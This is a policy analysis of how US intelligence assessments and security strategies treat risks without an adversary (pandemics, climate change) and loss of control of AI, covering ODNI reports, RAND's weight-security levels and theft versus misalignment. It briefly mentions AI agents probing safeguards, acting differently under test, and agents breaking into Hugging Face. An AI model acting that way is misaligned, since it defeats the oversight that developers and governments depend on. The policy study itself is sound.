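In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, Congress required an assessment of dangers that could set back civilization worldwide or cause human extinction in the next 30 years. Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024) wrote it at RAND, a research organization. The assessment covers AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND found that overall global catastrophic risk has been increasing and will probably keep increasing over the coming decade, although not because of supervolcanoes or asteroids.

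This assessment therefore includes AI as a risk in its own right, with or without an attacker. Van Abel and colleagues consider how AI could affect other dangers, including nuclear war, pandemics and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also consider "global human disempowerment", which is close to loss of control on the largest scale.

The 30-year period makes rare dangers more visible. An event with a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year has about a 0.5 percent chance of happening over five years, but 3 percent over thirty. The long period works well for asteroids, because astronomers can track many of them and their number hardly changes. Nobody knows what AI systems will exist in 2050 or how people will supervise them, so the method works less well for AI, where a longer period covers more of the danger but requires more guesswork.

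### An owner and a plan

An entry in a register can be useful even if its score is unreliable, because someone has to take responsibility for it. In the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), each risk has a lead department, which must make sure that planning, response and recovery arrangements are in place. Having a lead department would help with a danger that no agency considers its job. Expert panels with independent chairs also review the department's assessment. For loss of control, the lead department would presumably be DSIT, which also published the government's plan for taking advantage of AI. Outside review would be particularly valuable there, since DSIT has reasons to want AI to spread quickly.

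Listing a risk in a national register does not guarantee that anyone outside government will prepare for it. Pandemics are among the most severe risks in the 2026 register, but only 3.4 percent of the professionals BCI surveyed named pandemics or other diseases not caused by work as a top concern.

Officials also plan for consequences that many risks share, such as power cuts and mass casualties. A hospital's backup generator would help if an AI agent cut off its electricity, but it wouldn't stop the agent. To do that, officials would need to establish who can order a developer to shut down a system, who can disconnect the computers it runs on, and which essential services would fail if the system were shut down. They could write that plan and rehearse it with developers without agreeing on how likely such an event is.

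## How intelligence agencies have assessed climate change and pandemics

Governments created intelligence agencies to study adversaries, but American analysts have also been writing about disease and climate change for decades. Their work on these two subjects should show whether institutions built around hostile actors can recognize a danger that nobody intends, and whether anyone acts when they warn of one.

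### The 2000 estimate on infectious disease

A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is a joint judgment by the US intelligence agencies, prepared by the National Intelligence Council. A January 2000 NIE, *The Global Infectious Disease Threat and Its Implications for the United States* (Noah and Fidas, 2000), judged that new and returning diseases would endanger Americans at home and troops abroad over the next 20 years.

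They could do this without assessing anyone's intent. They compared death rates, drug resistance and health systems, and wrote three scenarios. In the one they thought most likely, the danger would grow for about ten years and then ease somewhat, unless something like a deadly and highly infectious new disease appeared. They also cited the US Institute of Medicine's view that the next major infectious threat to the country might be a previously unrecognized pathogen. The virus that causes COVID-19 appeared in late 2019, just before the end of the 20-year forecast period.

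Noah and Fidas also connected disease to the agencies' usual concerns. They reported that 40 to 60 percent of soldiers in Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo had HIV, and argued that armies losing so many officers would become less ready to fight. Infant mortality correlated strongly with political instability, so they called the link between disease and instability "indirect but real". The estimate ends with biological weapons in the hands of hostile states and terrorists, a threat with an attacker to assess. It still counted the harm to Americans, putting infectious disease deaths in the United States at about 170,000 a year, nearly double the rate of 1980.

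### Warning and action in 2020

The Director of National Intelligence also gives Congress an Annual Threat Assessment, a public summary of the main dangers to the country. Dilanian (2020) reports in *U.S. intel agencies warned of rising risk of outbreak like coronavirus* that the 2017 and 2018 editions listed a close relative of the COVID-19 virus as having "pandemic potential". In January 2019 the agencies judged that the country remained vulnerable to a large outbreak that could kill very many people and severely damage the world economy.

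The intelligence agencies published no assessment in early 2020. Two officials who had read the final draft told Time that it contained similar warnings. Dilanian reported that the agency chiefs were reluctant to testify in public because they might displease President Trump.

In December 2022 the Democratic majority on the House Intelligence Committee published a review of how intelligence agencies had handled COVID-19. It gives most of the credit to the National Center for Medical Intelligence (NCMI), a unit in the Defense Department. The introduction, by committee chairman Adam Schiff, gives the main dates.

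| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2019 | An NCMI analyst logs a public notice about the outbreak |
| January 24, 2020 | NCMI sees a roughly even chance of a global pandemic within four months |
| January 29 | The agencies issue their first formal order to all of them to collect more information |
| Early February | Analysts prepare an item for the president's daily briefing that calls containment unlikely |
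| March 13 | Trump declares a national emergency |

Seven weeks passed between NCMI's estimate and the emergency declaration. Schiff blames Trump for most of that delay, but he was one of Trump's leading opponents in Congress, which is a reason for some caution about that judgment. His criticism of the agencies is more convincing because it did not help his case against Trump.

Schiff found that the agencies had been slow to redirect their spies and sensors to the virus. CNN (2022) reported that they circulated the first valuable secret intelligence on it only in late January, and that medical analysts were frustrated by how little they had received. According to Fortune (2023), the most useful early warnings came from public reporting, diplomatic cables and medical experts. Schiff accepted that public health authorities would almost always be the first to notice a new disease, and thought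 secret intelligence was most valuable when a government hides how bad an outbreak is. An agency's experience with adversaries is therefore useful even for a natural hazard, if someone is concealing it.

The House Intelligence Committee (2022) blamed the slow response partly on careers and culture. It found that the agencies reward work on "hard threats", such as an adversary's plans or a foreign army, over work on "soft" ones, such as pandemics and climate change. Analysts had warned about pandemics repeatedly, but their managers kept putting people and money elsewhere. The analysts had not made the mistake that critics of Singer's formula describe, which is to score a virus as harmless because it lacks intent.

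Even the remedies used institutions designed for adversaries. The committee wanted a new center for global health security. As an interim step, Congress gave responsibility for "foreign biological threats" to the National Counterproliferation Center, an office concerned with the spread of weapons, and added "Biosecurity" to its name. Congress also told the agency that analyzes satellite imagery to study Chinese activities that endanger US security, working with an outside research institution. That study was to include early signs of outbreaks. Using existing offices was sensible, but it made some disease surveillance part of the study of China.

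### The search for the virus's origin

The day before the Democrats released their report, Republicans on the same committee published one about where the virus came from. The Washington Times (2022) quotes their conclusion that the virus "may have been tied to China's biological weapons research program" and escaped in an accident at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2021 the intelligence agencies had judged that nobody developed the virus as a biological weapon, although they disagreed about whether the first infection came from an animal or a laboratory.

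In March 2023 Congress unanimously passed a law requiring the intelligence agencies to declassify what they knew about links between the Wuhan laboratory and the virus that causes Covid-19. The following month, a House subcommittee held a hearing on China and the available intelligence. Its final report, in December 2024, concluded that the virus had most likely come from a laboratory in Wuhan, according to Dillinger's *House Covid-19 panel releases final report criticizing public health response*.

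The search for an origin did not necessarily take resources from preparation. The subcommittee's 520-page report also examined the public health response and offered lessons for future pandemics. The origin also has practical importance, because better laboratory safety would help prevent outbreaks that start in laboratories, and surveillance of animals would help prevent those that start in animals. Schiff wanted the country to prepare for both, and for a deliberate release. The claim about a weapons program went beyond the question of origin by suggesting a hostile purpose, which the agencies had already ruled out.

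A laboratory accident is also the closest equivalent in public health to losing control of AI. In both cases, an organization creates or stores something dangerous for its own reasons, and the dangerous thing escapes without anyone intending harm. Members of both parties took the possibility of an accident at a Chinese laboratory very seriously, but American foreign-intelligence agencies would have had much less authority to investigate a laboratory in Maryland.

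### Climate change as a cause of other threats

American intelligence work on the environment began in the early 1990s, but the National Intelligence Council's first full assessment of climate change came in 2008. The council's chairman, Thomas Fingar, told Congress that climate change would have wide-ranging effects on US security interests over the next 20 years. He expected it to worsen existing problems such as poverty and weak government, but he did not expect it alone to cause any state to collapse before 2030.

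The following year the CIA opened a small center on climate change and national security to study effects such as rising seas and competition for resources, not climate science. Senator John Barrasso tried to cut off its funding because he thought the CIA should concentrate on terrorists. The agency closed the center in 2012 and gave its work to an office that dealt with economics and energy.

President Biden ordered the first National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on climate change, which the National Intelligence Council published in 2021 as *Climate Change and International Responses Increasing Challenges to US National Security*. Its main judgments are that, in the period to 2040, countries will argue more about who should cut emissions and who should pay for it, and the physical effects of climate change will aggravate cross-border disputes. It also judges that developing countries will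 suffer most, which will increase the risk of instability and possibly of internal conflict.

In each case the analysts moved from a physical or economic change to something that states or armed groups might do.

| Change | What the analysts expected to follow |
|---|---|
| Less Arctic sea ice | Competition over shipping routes and minerals, with more military activity |
| Droughts and floods | Disputes over shared rivers, such as those that flow from India into Pakistan |
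| Failed harvests in Central America | More migration, including to the southern US border |
| A shift to clean energy | An advantage for China, which processed over half the world's supply of many key minerals |
| Failure to limit warming | One country trying to cool the planet without others' consent |

In assessing climate change, intelligence agencies relied on US government scientists, who had high confidence in forecasts of global temperature and moderate confidence in forecasts of regional weather. The agencies had only low to moderate confidence in how those physical changes would affect US security, because the effects depended on human decisions.

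The reason is partly arithmetical. In 2019 testimony, the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (2019) drew the connection as a chain that runs from climate conditions to an event such as a drought, then to social stress such as a food shortage, and finally to an outcome such as instability. Suppose an analyst is 90 percent sure of the first link and gives each of the other three a 70 percent chance if the one before it holds. The chance that the whole chain holds is

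0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.31

or 31 percent. The analyst would then report the danger as doubtful, although the first link is nearly certain. An analyst who counted deaths from heat would need fewer steps and could be more confident.

The 2021 estimate covered consequences abroad and left out many of those direct effects, including damage to the United States itself and to its military bases. It described China and India as critical to future temperatures, and the United States as the second-largest emitter, with falling emissions. It deliberately did not rely on minority scientific views, including the view that climate change is a near-term existential threat. That is a defensible way to form a central judgment, but it gives policymakers little help with unlikely catastrophes.

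Rod Schoonover, a former intelligence official who had worked on the environment under Obama and Trump, praised the estimate but told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) that it lacked a single leading statement conveying how serious and immediate the risks were. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2021), the historian Calder Walton said he expected the agencies to concentrate on what he called "secondary" threats, such as terrorism arising from scarcity. The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, described the agencies as unsure of their role on climate change.

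### The omissions of 2025 and 2026

For more than a decade, the Annual Threat Assessment mentioned climate change under presidents of both parties. The 2019 edition, published during Trump's first term, covered the threats it posed to infrastructure, health, water and food. The 2025 edition did not mention climate change, as Sikorsky (2025) noted in *2025 Annual Threat Assessment First in Over A Decade to Omit Climate*.

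Senator Angus King asked the director, Tulsi Gabbard, whether climate change had been solved. According to Asia Times, she replied that she had focused on "the most extreme and critical direct threats to our national security". Intelligence analysts had argued for years that climate change mattered mainly because it aggravated other dangers, which gave a director who wanted only direct threats a reason to drop it.

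The 2026 Annual Threat Assessment again left out climate change. Sikorsky (2026), in *US Intelligence Community’s 2026 Annual Threat Assessment Ignores Climate Change*, found one sentence on extreme weather, included because storms and droughts drive migration from poor countries. The section on the Arctic discussed China's interest in a region that was becoming more "accessible", but did not explain why access was increasing. The assessment therefore kept the consequences of climate change that involved migrants or rivals, but did not mention climate change as their cause.

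Gabbard had also gutted the office on the National Intelligence Council that covered climate and the environment, and accused it of pursuing a political agenda. Sikorsky, whose center campaigns for more attention to climate security, regards these decisions as political interference. The contrast with 2019 supports her, because climate science had not weakened since then. Gabbard (2026) told senators that the assessment followed the priorities of Trump's National Security Strategy. Analysts who take their priorities from a policy are poorly placed to warn that it has missed something. Other governments have done more. Sikorsky cites a German intelligence assessment of climate risk in 2024 and a British report on nature and security in 2026.

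### Threats without enemies

The British scholar Gwyn Prins called dangers of this kind *Threats Without Enemies*, the title of a 1993 book he edited on environmental insecurity. People damage the environment mainly through ordinary activities such as farming, driving and heating their homes. A government has nobody to defeat or deter, and its own citizens are among those causing the harm.

The American political scientist Daniel Deudney had already argued in 1990 that governments should not treat environmental damage as a national security issue. One of his reasons was that environmental damage has little in common with violence. People use violence deliberately, whereas environmental damage is mostly a side effect of other activities. Armies are secretive, centralized and hierarchical, but protecting the environment requires millions of people to change what they do. He added that if every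 serious danger to life counted as a security threat, the term would lose its meaning.

His second claim was that the language of national security could backfire, because it appeals to people's loyalty to their own country against others, while most environmental problems require countries to cooperate. His third was that environmental damage was unlikely to cause wars between states.

The records support much of Deudney's argument. The CIA's secrecy helped little in the first weeks of COVID-19, when the best information was public. The 2021 estimate presented climate change, a shared problem, partly as a contest over minerals and the Arctic. However, whether his first claim holds depends on what an agency does. An intelligence analyst can warn about a drought without treating it as an enemy, and the analysts who wrote about microbes in 2000 did not treat them as enemies.

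A group of scholars known as the Copenhagen School studied what people do when they call something a security issue. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described "securitization", in which a leader presents something as a threat to the survival of a state or other valued group and claims that it justifies measures outside ordinary politics. Securitization succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts the claim. Wæver usually preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, where people can debate them and hold officials to account.

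American officials never fully securitized climate change by this standard. They called it a threat, but Congress did not accept that it justified emergency measures, and the CIA could close its climate center after three years. COVID-19 is a better example of securitization. From March 2020 until May 2023, the US government used a public health law to expel migrants at its borders without the usual chance to seek asylum. It used this emergency power against foreigners even though the threat was a disease rather than an adversary.

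### What security attention brought

People who defend calling climate change a security issue can point to practical benefits. In the early 1990s the CIA gave selected environmental scientists access to secret data under a program called Medea. In 1995 President Clinton declassified more than 800,000 old spy-satellite photographs, which scientists could use to study how land and ice had changed. The Navy also released measurements of Arctic ice that its submarines had made for military reasons, and researchers used them to show that the ice was thinning.

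Funding sometimes followed these assessments too. The Clinton administration declared HIV/AIDS a national security threat in 2000, shortly after the estimate by Noah and Fidas. In 2003, President George W. Bush began an international AIDS program that has since spent more than $100 billion. Religious and humanitarian groups had campaigned for such a program, so security was only one of the reasons for it.

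The best argument for having intelligence agencies study climate change and pandemics is therefore that they sometimes have data or equipment that nobody else has. The argument is weaker when they only repeat public science. Funding that depends on a security argument can also disappear when a new director has different priorities, as happened to the climate analysts.

### What carries over to AI

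American agencies have assessed dangers without an attacker for more than 25 years, so the lack of an enemy would not stop them from writing an estimate on loss of control of AI. The estimate's scope would matter more. If analysts limited it to effects abroad, as they did with climate change in 2021, they would consider what might happen if a Chinese company lost control of its AI, but not if an American company did. This restriction did less harm in the earlier cases because public health authorities and science agencies were already studying those dangers at home and had decades of data.

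Analysts would also have weaker evidence about loss of control than about climate change. Climate scientists publish their measurements, and the agencies could start from a broad scientific consensus. But experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, and AI developers hold much of the evidence privately. Noah and Fidas cautioned that many countries underreported disease, partly because they feared losing trade and tourists. A developer worried about customers or lawsuits has a similar reason to say little about a misaligned model.

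In other respects, AI differs from both dangers. Pathogens can evolve in response to countermeasures, as bacteria do when they become resistant to antibiotics, but they cannot plan. An AI agent can look for gaps in its safeguards and may behave differently in a test. Intelligence officers' experience with deception could therefore be more useful against a misaligned AI than it was against a virus.

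AI also has identifiable makers. The most advanced systems come from a small number of companies, which could stop training or running them, whereas nobody could have ordered a natural pandemic to stop, and cutting emissions requires changes by billions of people. Deudney's contrast between centralized armies and dispersed polluters is much weaker for AI, because a government could supervise a few companies without making them enemies. It would still face one difficulty of climate policy, since a country that stops alone bears the losses while others continue.

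AI could also leave much less time to respond than a pandemic does. In January 2020 the agencies took five days after NCMI's even-odds estimate to order more collection, and the president took another six weeks to declare an emergency. The entire break-in at Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days.

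## What US threat assessments and security strategies say about AI

American intelligence agencies have assessed viruses and droughts, so they could in principle assess loss of control of AI. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, publishes the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*. The 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions describe AI mostly as something rival countries might use or lead in. Only two sentences, both in the 2026 edition, mention human control of AI systems.

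Presidents and their departments also publish strategies and plans, in which they explain what the government means to do. Five of these deal with AI:

- the National Security Strategy of 2022, in which President Biden set out his priorities
- Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI of October 2024, which gave agencies instructions
- the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025
- Trump's National Security Strategy of 2025
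- the National Defense Strategy of January 2026, which guides the Pentagon.

### A rule for sorting the passages

For this comparison, a passage is a paragraph or bullet point that mentions AI or a type of AI, such as large language models. To sort it, a reader looks for whoever or whatever would cause the harm or the lost advantage, going only by the words of the passage. There are five possible sources:

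- **Foreign rival:** a state, its armed forces or its companies gain on the United States in AI or use AI against it.
- **Criminal or terrorist:** a person or group outside government uses AI to do harm.
- **Theft:** someone takes American technology.
- **Failure of a US system:** an AI system that Americans use is unreliable or unpredictable.
- **AI acting without direction:** the danger comes from a system's own autonomy, or from people losing control of it.

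A passage counts under each of its sources, if it has any. The table gives examples in order of publication.

| Document | What it contains | Source of danger |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 National Security Strategy | Competition with China over advanced technology | Foreign rival |
| 2024 threat assessment | Chinese military research on AI for "target detection and identification, and autonomous systems" | Foreign rival |
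| 2024 threat assessment | Chinese "acquisition and theft" of intellectual property | Theft |
| October 2024 memorandum | Foreign spying on the American AI industry | Theft |
| October 2024 memorandum | Tests of whether models can "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" | AI acting without direction |
| 2025 threat assessment | China's strategy to become "the world's most influential AI power by 2030" | Foreign rival |
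| 2025 threat assessment | Russia's "highly-capable deepfakes" | Foreign rival |
| AI Action Plan | Malicious people who use AI to make pathogens | Criminal or terrorist |
| AI Action Plan | Advanced systems whose inner workings are "poorly understood" | Failure of a US system |
| 2025 National Security Strategy | A contest over whose AI technology and standards the world adopts | Foreign rival |
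| 2026 National Defense Strategy | AI as a technology for defense manufacturers to adopt | None |
| 2026 threat assessment | China as "the most capable competitor in the AI space" | Foreign rival |
| 2026 threat assessment | The need for humans to "maintain control of the machines" | AI acting without direction |
| 2026 threat assessment | The "risk of AI autonomy" | AI acting without direction |

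Some of these classifications are debatable. A model that can "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" might be pursuing its own objective or carrying out a criminal's plan without further help. The word "autonomously" puts the passage in the last category, but another reader could reasonably count it as misuse.

### Rivals in 2024 and 2025

ODNI's 2024 threat assessment described AI mainly as one of the technologies China hoped would make it a scientific superpower. It reported that a state-owned Chinese company had signaled plans to invest at least $13.7 billion in AI and other new industries, and that Beijing wanted international support for its vision of AI governance. It also noted that Chinese influence campaigns were "experimenting with generative AI". ExecutiveGov (2024), a trade publication, highlighted two more dangers from the assessment: computer viruses made with AI, and the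 possible use of generative AI by China, Russia and Iran to interfere in American elections.

The 2024 edition also had a chapter on problems that cross borders, with a section on disruptive technology. Analysts could use such a chapter for dangers that did not belong to any one country. AIP's *Threat of Novel Tech Featured in Annual US Intelligence Report* quotes an assessment from before 2025 as warning about how fast new technologies, particularly AI and biotechnology, were developing and spreading. This danger is vague, but it does not involve an attacker.

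The 2025 edition had no such chapter. ODNI arranged it "by actor or perpetrator", with criminals and terrorists first, followed by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The COVID-19 pandemic appeared under China, and no section would have fit loss of control of an American AI system. Steptoe's *US Intelligence's 2025 Worldwide Threat Assessment* (2025), a law firm's note for businesses, called the edition narrower in scope than earlier ones.

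The 2025 edition mentions AI in eight passages, all about foreign rivals. Five are about China, one of which also covers theft, and three are about Russia. Four of the eight involve deception. Analysts expected the Chinese military to use language models to create fake news and imitate people. They also described AI-generated news anchors that pro-China accounts had used in 2024 to stir up arguments among Americans about drugs, immigration and abortion. They reported that Russia was using AI to make deepfakes and to defend against drones.

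### Human control in the 2026 assessment

In its March 2026 report, ODNI gave AI its own heading in a chapter on technological challenges, directly after the chapter on threats to the American homeland. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) treated this as a major change. The AI section takes up a little over one page of the 34-page report.

It opens by calling AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" that lets machines simulate human learning, creativity and autonomy. The analysts add that it is essential that "humans maintain control of the machines and how AI is used", but they do not explain how people might lose control or what would happen then. The next paragraph begins with the advantage the United States gets from leading in AI. If Zwetsloot and Dafoe are right about competitive pressure, trying to stay ahead could make it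 harder to keep control, but the analysts do not discuss any conflict between the two aims.

The other sentence about control ends a bullet point on how armies and intelligence agencies use AI. The analysts write that AI has already influenced targeting in recent conflicts, could help design weapons and "increase the autonomy of uncrewed vehicles", and helps intelligence analysts make sense of very large datasets. They warn that these uses require "careful human engineering to appropriately mitigate risk of AI autonomy" before anyone deploys them widely.

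"Risk of AI autonomy" could mean a drone that attacks without a person's approval, software that makes bad decisions in unfamiliar conditions, or a misaligned system that pursues objectives of its own. The drone is the most natural reading because the passage mentions uncrewed vehicles. Nothing in the passage suggests a misaligned system. The proposed remedy, careful engineering before deployment, is close to what safety engineers recommend for any hazardous machine.

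In the military chapter, the analysts again discuss autonomous weapons, reporting that these weapons have shortened the time armies in Ukraine take to adapt their tactics, sometimes to a few weeks. They treat the weapons as part of an army's capability and do not consider what might happen if an army lost control of them.

Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard used stronger language when she presented the report to the Senate Intelligence Committee on March 18. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Gabbard (2026) said it would be critical for humans to stay in control of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". The written report describes autonomy as a property that engineers have to manage, but Gabbard described the machine itself as making the threat, as a hostile state would. She had told senators at the start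 that she was conveying the agencies' assessment and not her own views, so her remark is the closest the agencies came to describing AI as a threat actor.

Gabbard's prepared remarks, in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), mention China's aim of overtaking the United States by 2030. They then describe the widespread use of AI as risky "even if China does completely overtake the U.S.", where a "not" may be missing. Either way, the danger does not depend on which country leads, a point that Jay Clayton's later argument for being first leaves out. When she spoke, Gabbard omitted the reference to 2030 and the comparison with China, but called the risks "serious".

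Her testimony also included the only mention of criminal AI use in that year's material. She said that in August 2025 hackers used an AI tool to extort organizations including governments, health services and religious institutions. The written report's section on cyber threats does not mention AI.

### A warning without an estimate

Nine passages in the 2026 report mention AI. By the sorting rule, they compare with the previous year's as follows.

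| Source of danger | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign rival | 8 | 4 |
| Criminal or terrorist | 0 | 0 |
| Theft | 1 | 0 |
| Failure of a US system | 0 | 0 |
| AI acting without direction | 0 | 2 |
| None | 0 | 3 |

There are so few passages that judging one or two differently would noticeably change the proportions. But analysts clearly changed the subjects they covered in writing about AI, adding human control and dropping theft and deception. Defense One also noticed the absence of disinformation.

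The two sentences on human control also offer advice, whereas most of the report consists of estimates that events can later prove right or wrong. For example, analysts expect the number of missiles able to reach the United States to grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, and they judge that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027. They do not estimate how likely people are to lose control of AI, describe a case or list any warning signs. Similarly, Gabbard introduced her testimony's statement about China's strength in AI with "The IC assesses" (IC stands for intelligence community), but not her sentence about keeping humans in control.

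Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets rules for the agencies' analysis, assigns probability ranges to terms such as "likely" (55 to 80 percent) and "almost certainly" (95 to 99 percent). The lowest term, "remote", means a 1 to 5 percent chance. Analysts could therefore have called the chance of a severe loss of control in the coming year remote, or explained that they had too little evidence to judge, and Congress could have questioned them about either statement.

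The scale has no word for chances below 1 percent, and the assessment mainly covers the year ahead. Analysts could therefore leave out a rare catastrophe every year, even if it was fairly likely to happen over several decades.

ODNI writes in the introduction to its technology chapter that AI and quantum computing create risks that "require serious analysis and mitigation from the outset". The published report contains no such analysis of human control of AI. Analysts may have done some in secret, since ODNI offers policymakers further information in a classified setting.

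The National Interest (2026) rated the US threat assessment above the administration's security and defense strategies, and gave it a strong grade for its analysis of cyber threats and its focus on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

### Safety language in strategies and plans

The US government's most direct instructions about AI safety appear in directives to its own agencies rather than in its assessments of foreign threats. Biden's memorandum of October 2024 made foreign spying on the American AI industry a higher priority for intelligence agencies. It also told the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's main testing body for AI, to seek voluntary tests of at least two advanced models before their release. The tests were to cover a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons, to act maliciously on its own, and to automate the development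 of other models that could act maliciously on their own.

The memorandum's definition of AI safety included malicious use, accidents and "unintended behavior". An accompanying framework for national security agencies addressed poor performance by the agencies' own AI systems and barred the agencies from using AI to replace the people involved in a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden's officials could therefore treat misuse, accident and autonomy as parts of one problem without first deciding whether an AI system was an adversary.

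Much of the Trump administration's Action Plan, whose full title begins "Winning the Race", concerns removing regulations, building data centers and exporting American technology. It also recommends research on explaining why a model produces a particular result (interpretability) and on keeping a system's behavior within limits its operators set (control). The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would lead this work with the Commerce Department's AI testing center and the National Science Foundation.

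The plan justifies this research as a way to make advanced AI easier to use in defense and other areas where lives are at stake. Such use is hard because developers often cannot explain a model's output and so have trouble predicting its behavior. The research would help with misalignment whatever the reason for funding it. However, an official who wants predictable systems so that they can be deployed sooner may stop once they seem reliable enough for the task, while one worried about losing control would also want to know whether they behave well only in tests.

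The plan also asks the government to evaluate advanced models for national security risks. Its main examples are cyberattacks and weapons capable of mass casualties, and in both cases a person does the harm. The 2024 memorandum had listed both of these and autonomous behavior.

The broader strategies say less about safety. Biden's 2022 strategy includes "trusted artificial intelligence" in a list of military technologies worth investing in, but only the word "trusted" concerns safety. Its best-known judgment is that China alone has both "the intent to reshape the international order" and, increasingly, the power to do it, which restates Singer's formula. Trump's 2025 strategy says that American AI technology and standards should lead the world. The 2026 defense strategy presents AI mainly as a way to rebuild the American defense industry.

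### The analysts' method

One explanation for how little ODNI has published on loss of control is that its analysts have learned to look for adversaries. The foreword to the 2026 assessment says that part of the job of intelligence is to give early warning of changes in "adversary intent and capabilities". An analyst who starts with adversaries will study what China wants to do with AI and may never ask what could go wrong with an American model.

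But the method does not force analysts to leave out harm that has no hostile purpose. In the 2026 chapter on weapons of mass destruction, the same analysts warn that advances in biotechnology could lead to "the unintentional release of pathogens". They also say that an accident near the Senkaku Islands, which both Japan and China claim, could escalate into a conflict neither side wanted, and they mention the spread of Ebola and mpox in Africa.

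### Legal remit and political direction

Another explanation is that nobody asked the agencies to examine American AI companies. Under Section 617 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for 2021, Congress requires the Annual Threat Assessment to cover "worldwide threats" to national security. Those could include threats within the United States, and the 2026 edition begins with domestic dangers. But most of them, such as Mexican drug cartels and Americans inspired by foreign terrorist groups, have a foreign connection. A training run that goes wrong in California might not have a foreign connection, and American intelligence agencies have limited authority to investigate such an event.

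This explanation fits the difference between the assessments and the plans. The 2024 memorandum and the Action Plan direct American agencies, and both deal with systems that behave unpredictably or act on their own. The explanation fits the presidential strategies less well, because a president can include any danger to the country in a National Security Strategy. The 2025 strategy's emphasis on competition was therefore a choice rather than a legal requirement.

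The agencies' remit does not explain what they omit about other countries either. If a Chinese AI system escaped its developers' control, or a Russian one misidentified a target during a crisis with NATO, the danger would come from abroad and belong in a report on worldwide threats. The 2025 edition describes China's pursuit of "intelligent weapons" and Russia's use of AI on the battlefield. It treats both as additions to a rival's strength and does not discuss the possibility that the rival might lose control of them. The 2026 edition warns about autonomy in general but does not connect the warning to any particular country. The habit of looking for adversaries is a better explanation, because an analyst who asks only how well a rival's weapon will work is likely to overlook the ways it could fail.

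Political direction best explains the changes from year to year. Section 617 applied to all three editions, and there is no sign that the agencies changed their basic method. The 2025 edition, published shortly after Trump returned to office, dropped the section on disruptive technology. The 2026 edition followed the priorities of his strategy and added a technology chapter. The two sentences on human control appeared under an administration that wanted to win the AI race, so political influence did not work only against safety.

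The agencies' remit therefore explains most of their silence about American systems, and their method explains their silence about accidents in rival countries. Changing only the remit would not be enough. If Congress told the agencies to cover American AI developers, analysts with the same habits might look for foreign spies in the laboratories and pay less attention to the models.

### The Bletchley Declaration

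American officials had already accepted clearer language about control. In November 2023, at Britain's Bletchley Park summit, the United States, China, more than two dozen other countries and the European Union agreed on a declaration about AI. They recognized that serious risks could arise from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The declaration lists misuse and misalignment together and does not require an adversary for either.

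The declaration was a diplomatic statement, not an intelligence assessment, so it doesn't estimate how likely the danger is either. It does show that rival governments were willing to endorse a one-sentence description of the danger.

The risk study that the Super Intelligence Force commissioned may come closer to an assessment. The Annual Threat Assessment could also change. The 2026 edition used information available up to March 14, four months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Analysts writing the next edition will have real incidents to examine, but the best documented began at American companies and a British government institute, not in a rival country.

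## Whether concern about theft and espionage displaces misalignment

American officials have published little about losing control of AI, but they have made clear that they want to stop foreign spies from stealing it. Critics worry that focusing on theft takes money and attention away from misalignment. This is plausible because governments employ few people who understand advanced AI, but it is hard to test because it depends on what governments would have done otherwise.

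### A known thief and a valuable object

Theft of model weights fits threat assessment very well because the likely thieves are foreign intelligence services, criminals and disloyal employees, whom security agencies have studied for decades. The weights are also worth stealing. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates that training GPT-4 cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Someone who had copied such a model could run it for less than half a cent per 750 words. Governments already know how to guard valuable secrets, with vetted staff, locked rooms and isolated networks, but nobody has an equally settled list of measures against misalignment.

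For the report, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill. They listed 38 ways an attacker might get at a model's weights, most of which attackers had already used against other targets, and estimated how feasible each way would be for each class. They then defined a security level to match each class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of security |
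|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Not specified |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Not specified |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 2 |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in their routine operations | 4 |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 8 |

RAND judged that no developer could yet reach level 5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. It limited the report to the theft, copying or imitation of weights, and left out tampering and misuse by legitimate customers. A developer could therefore meet every requirement of level 5 while its model pursued the wrong objectives.

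The levels have since become a common vocabulary for AI security. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the RAND research, uses them to criticize companies' plans. Google DeepMind, for example, planned only level 2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Nevo wants the White House to coordinate a national effort lasting two to three years. It would protect models from sabotage and tampering as well as theft, and would eventually include secure data centers costing tens of billions of dollars. RAND has also studied how regulators get nuclear plants, chemical companies and hospitals to follow security standards. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extended the five levels to the know-how behind a model, which an employee can give away in a short conversation.

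### A test for displacement

Concern about theft and espionage displaces misalignment if misalignment gets less money, staff, legislation or official attention than it would have had without that concern:

displacement = what misalignment would have received − what it receives

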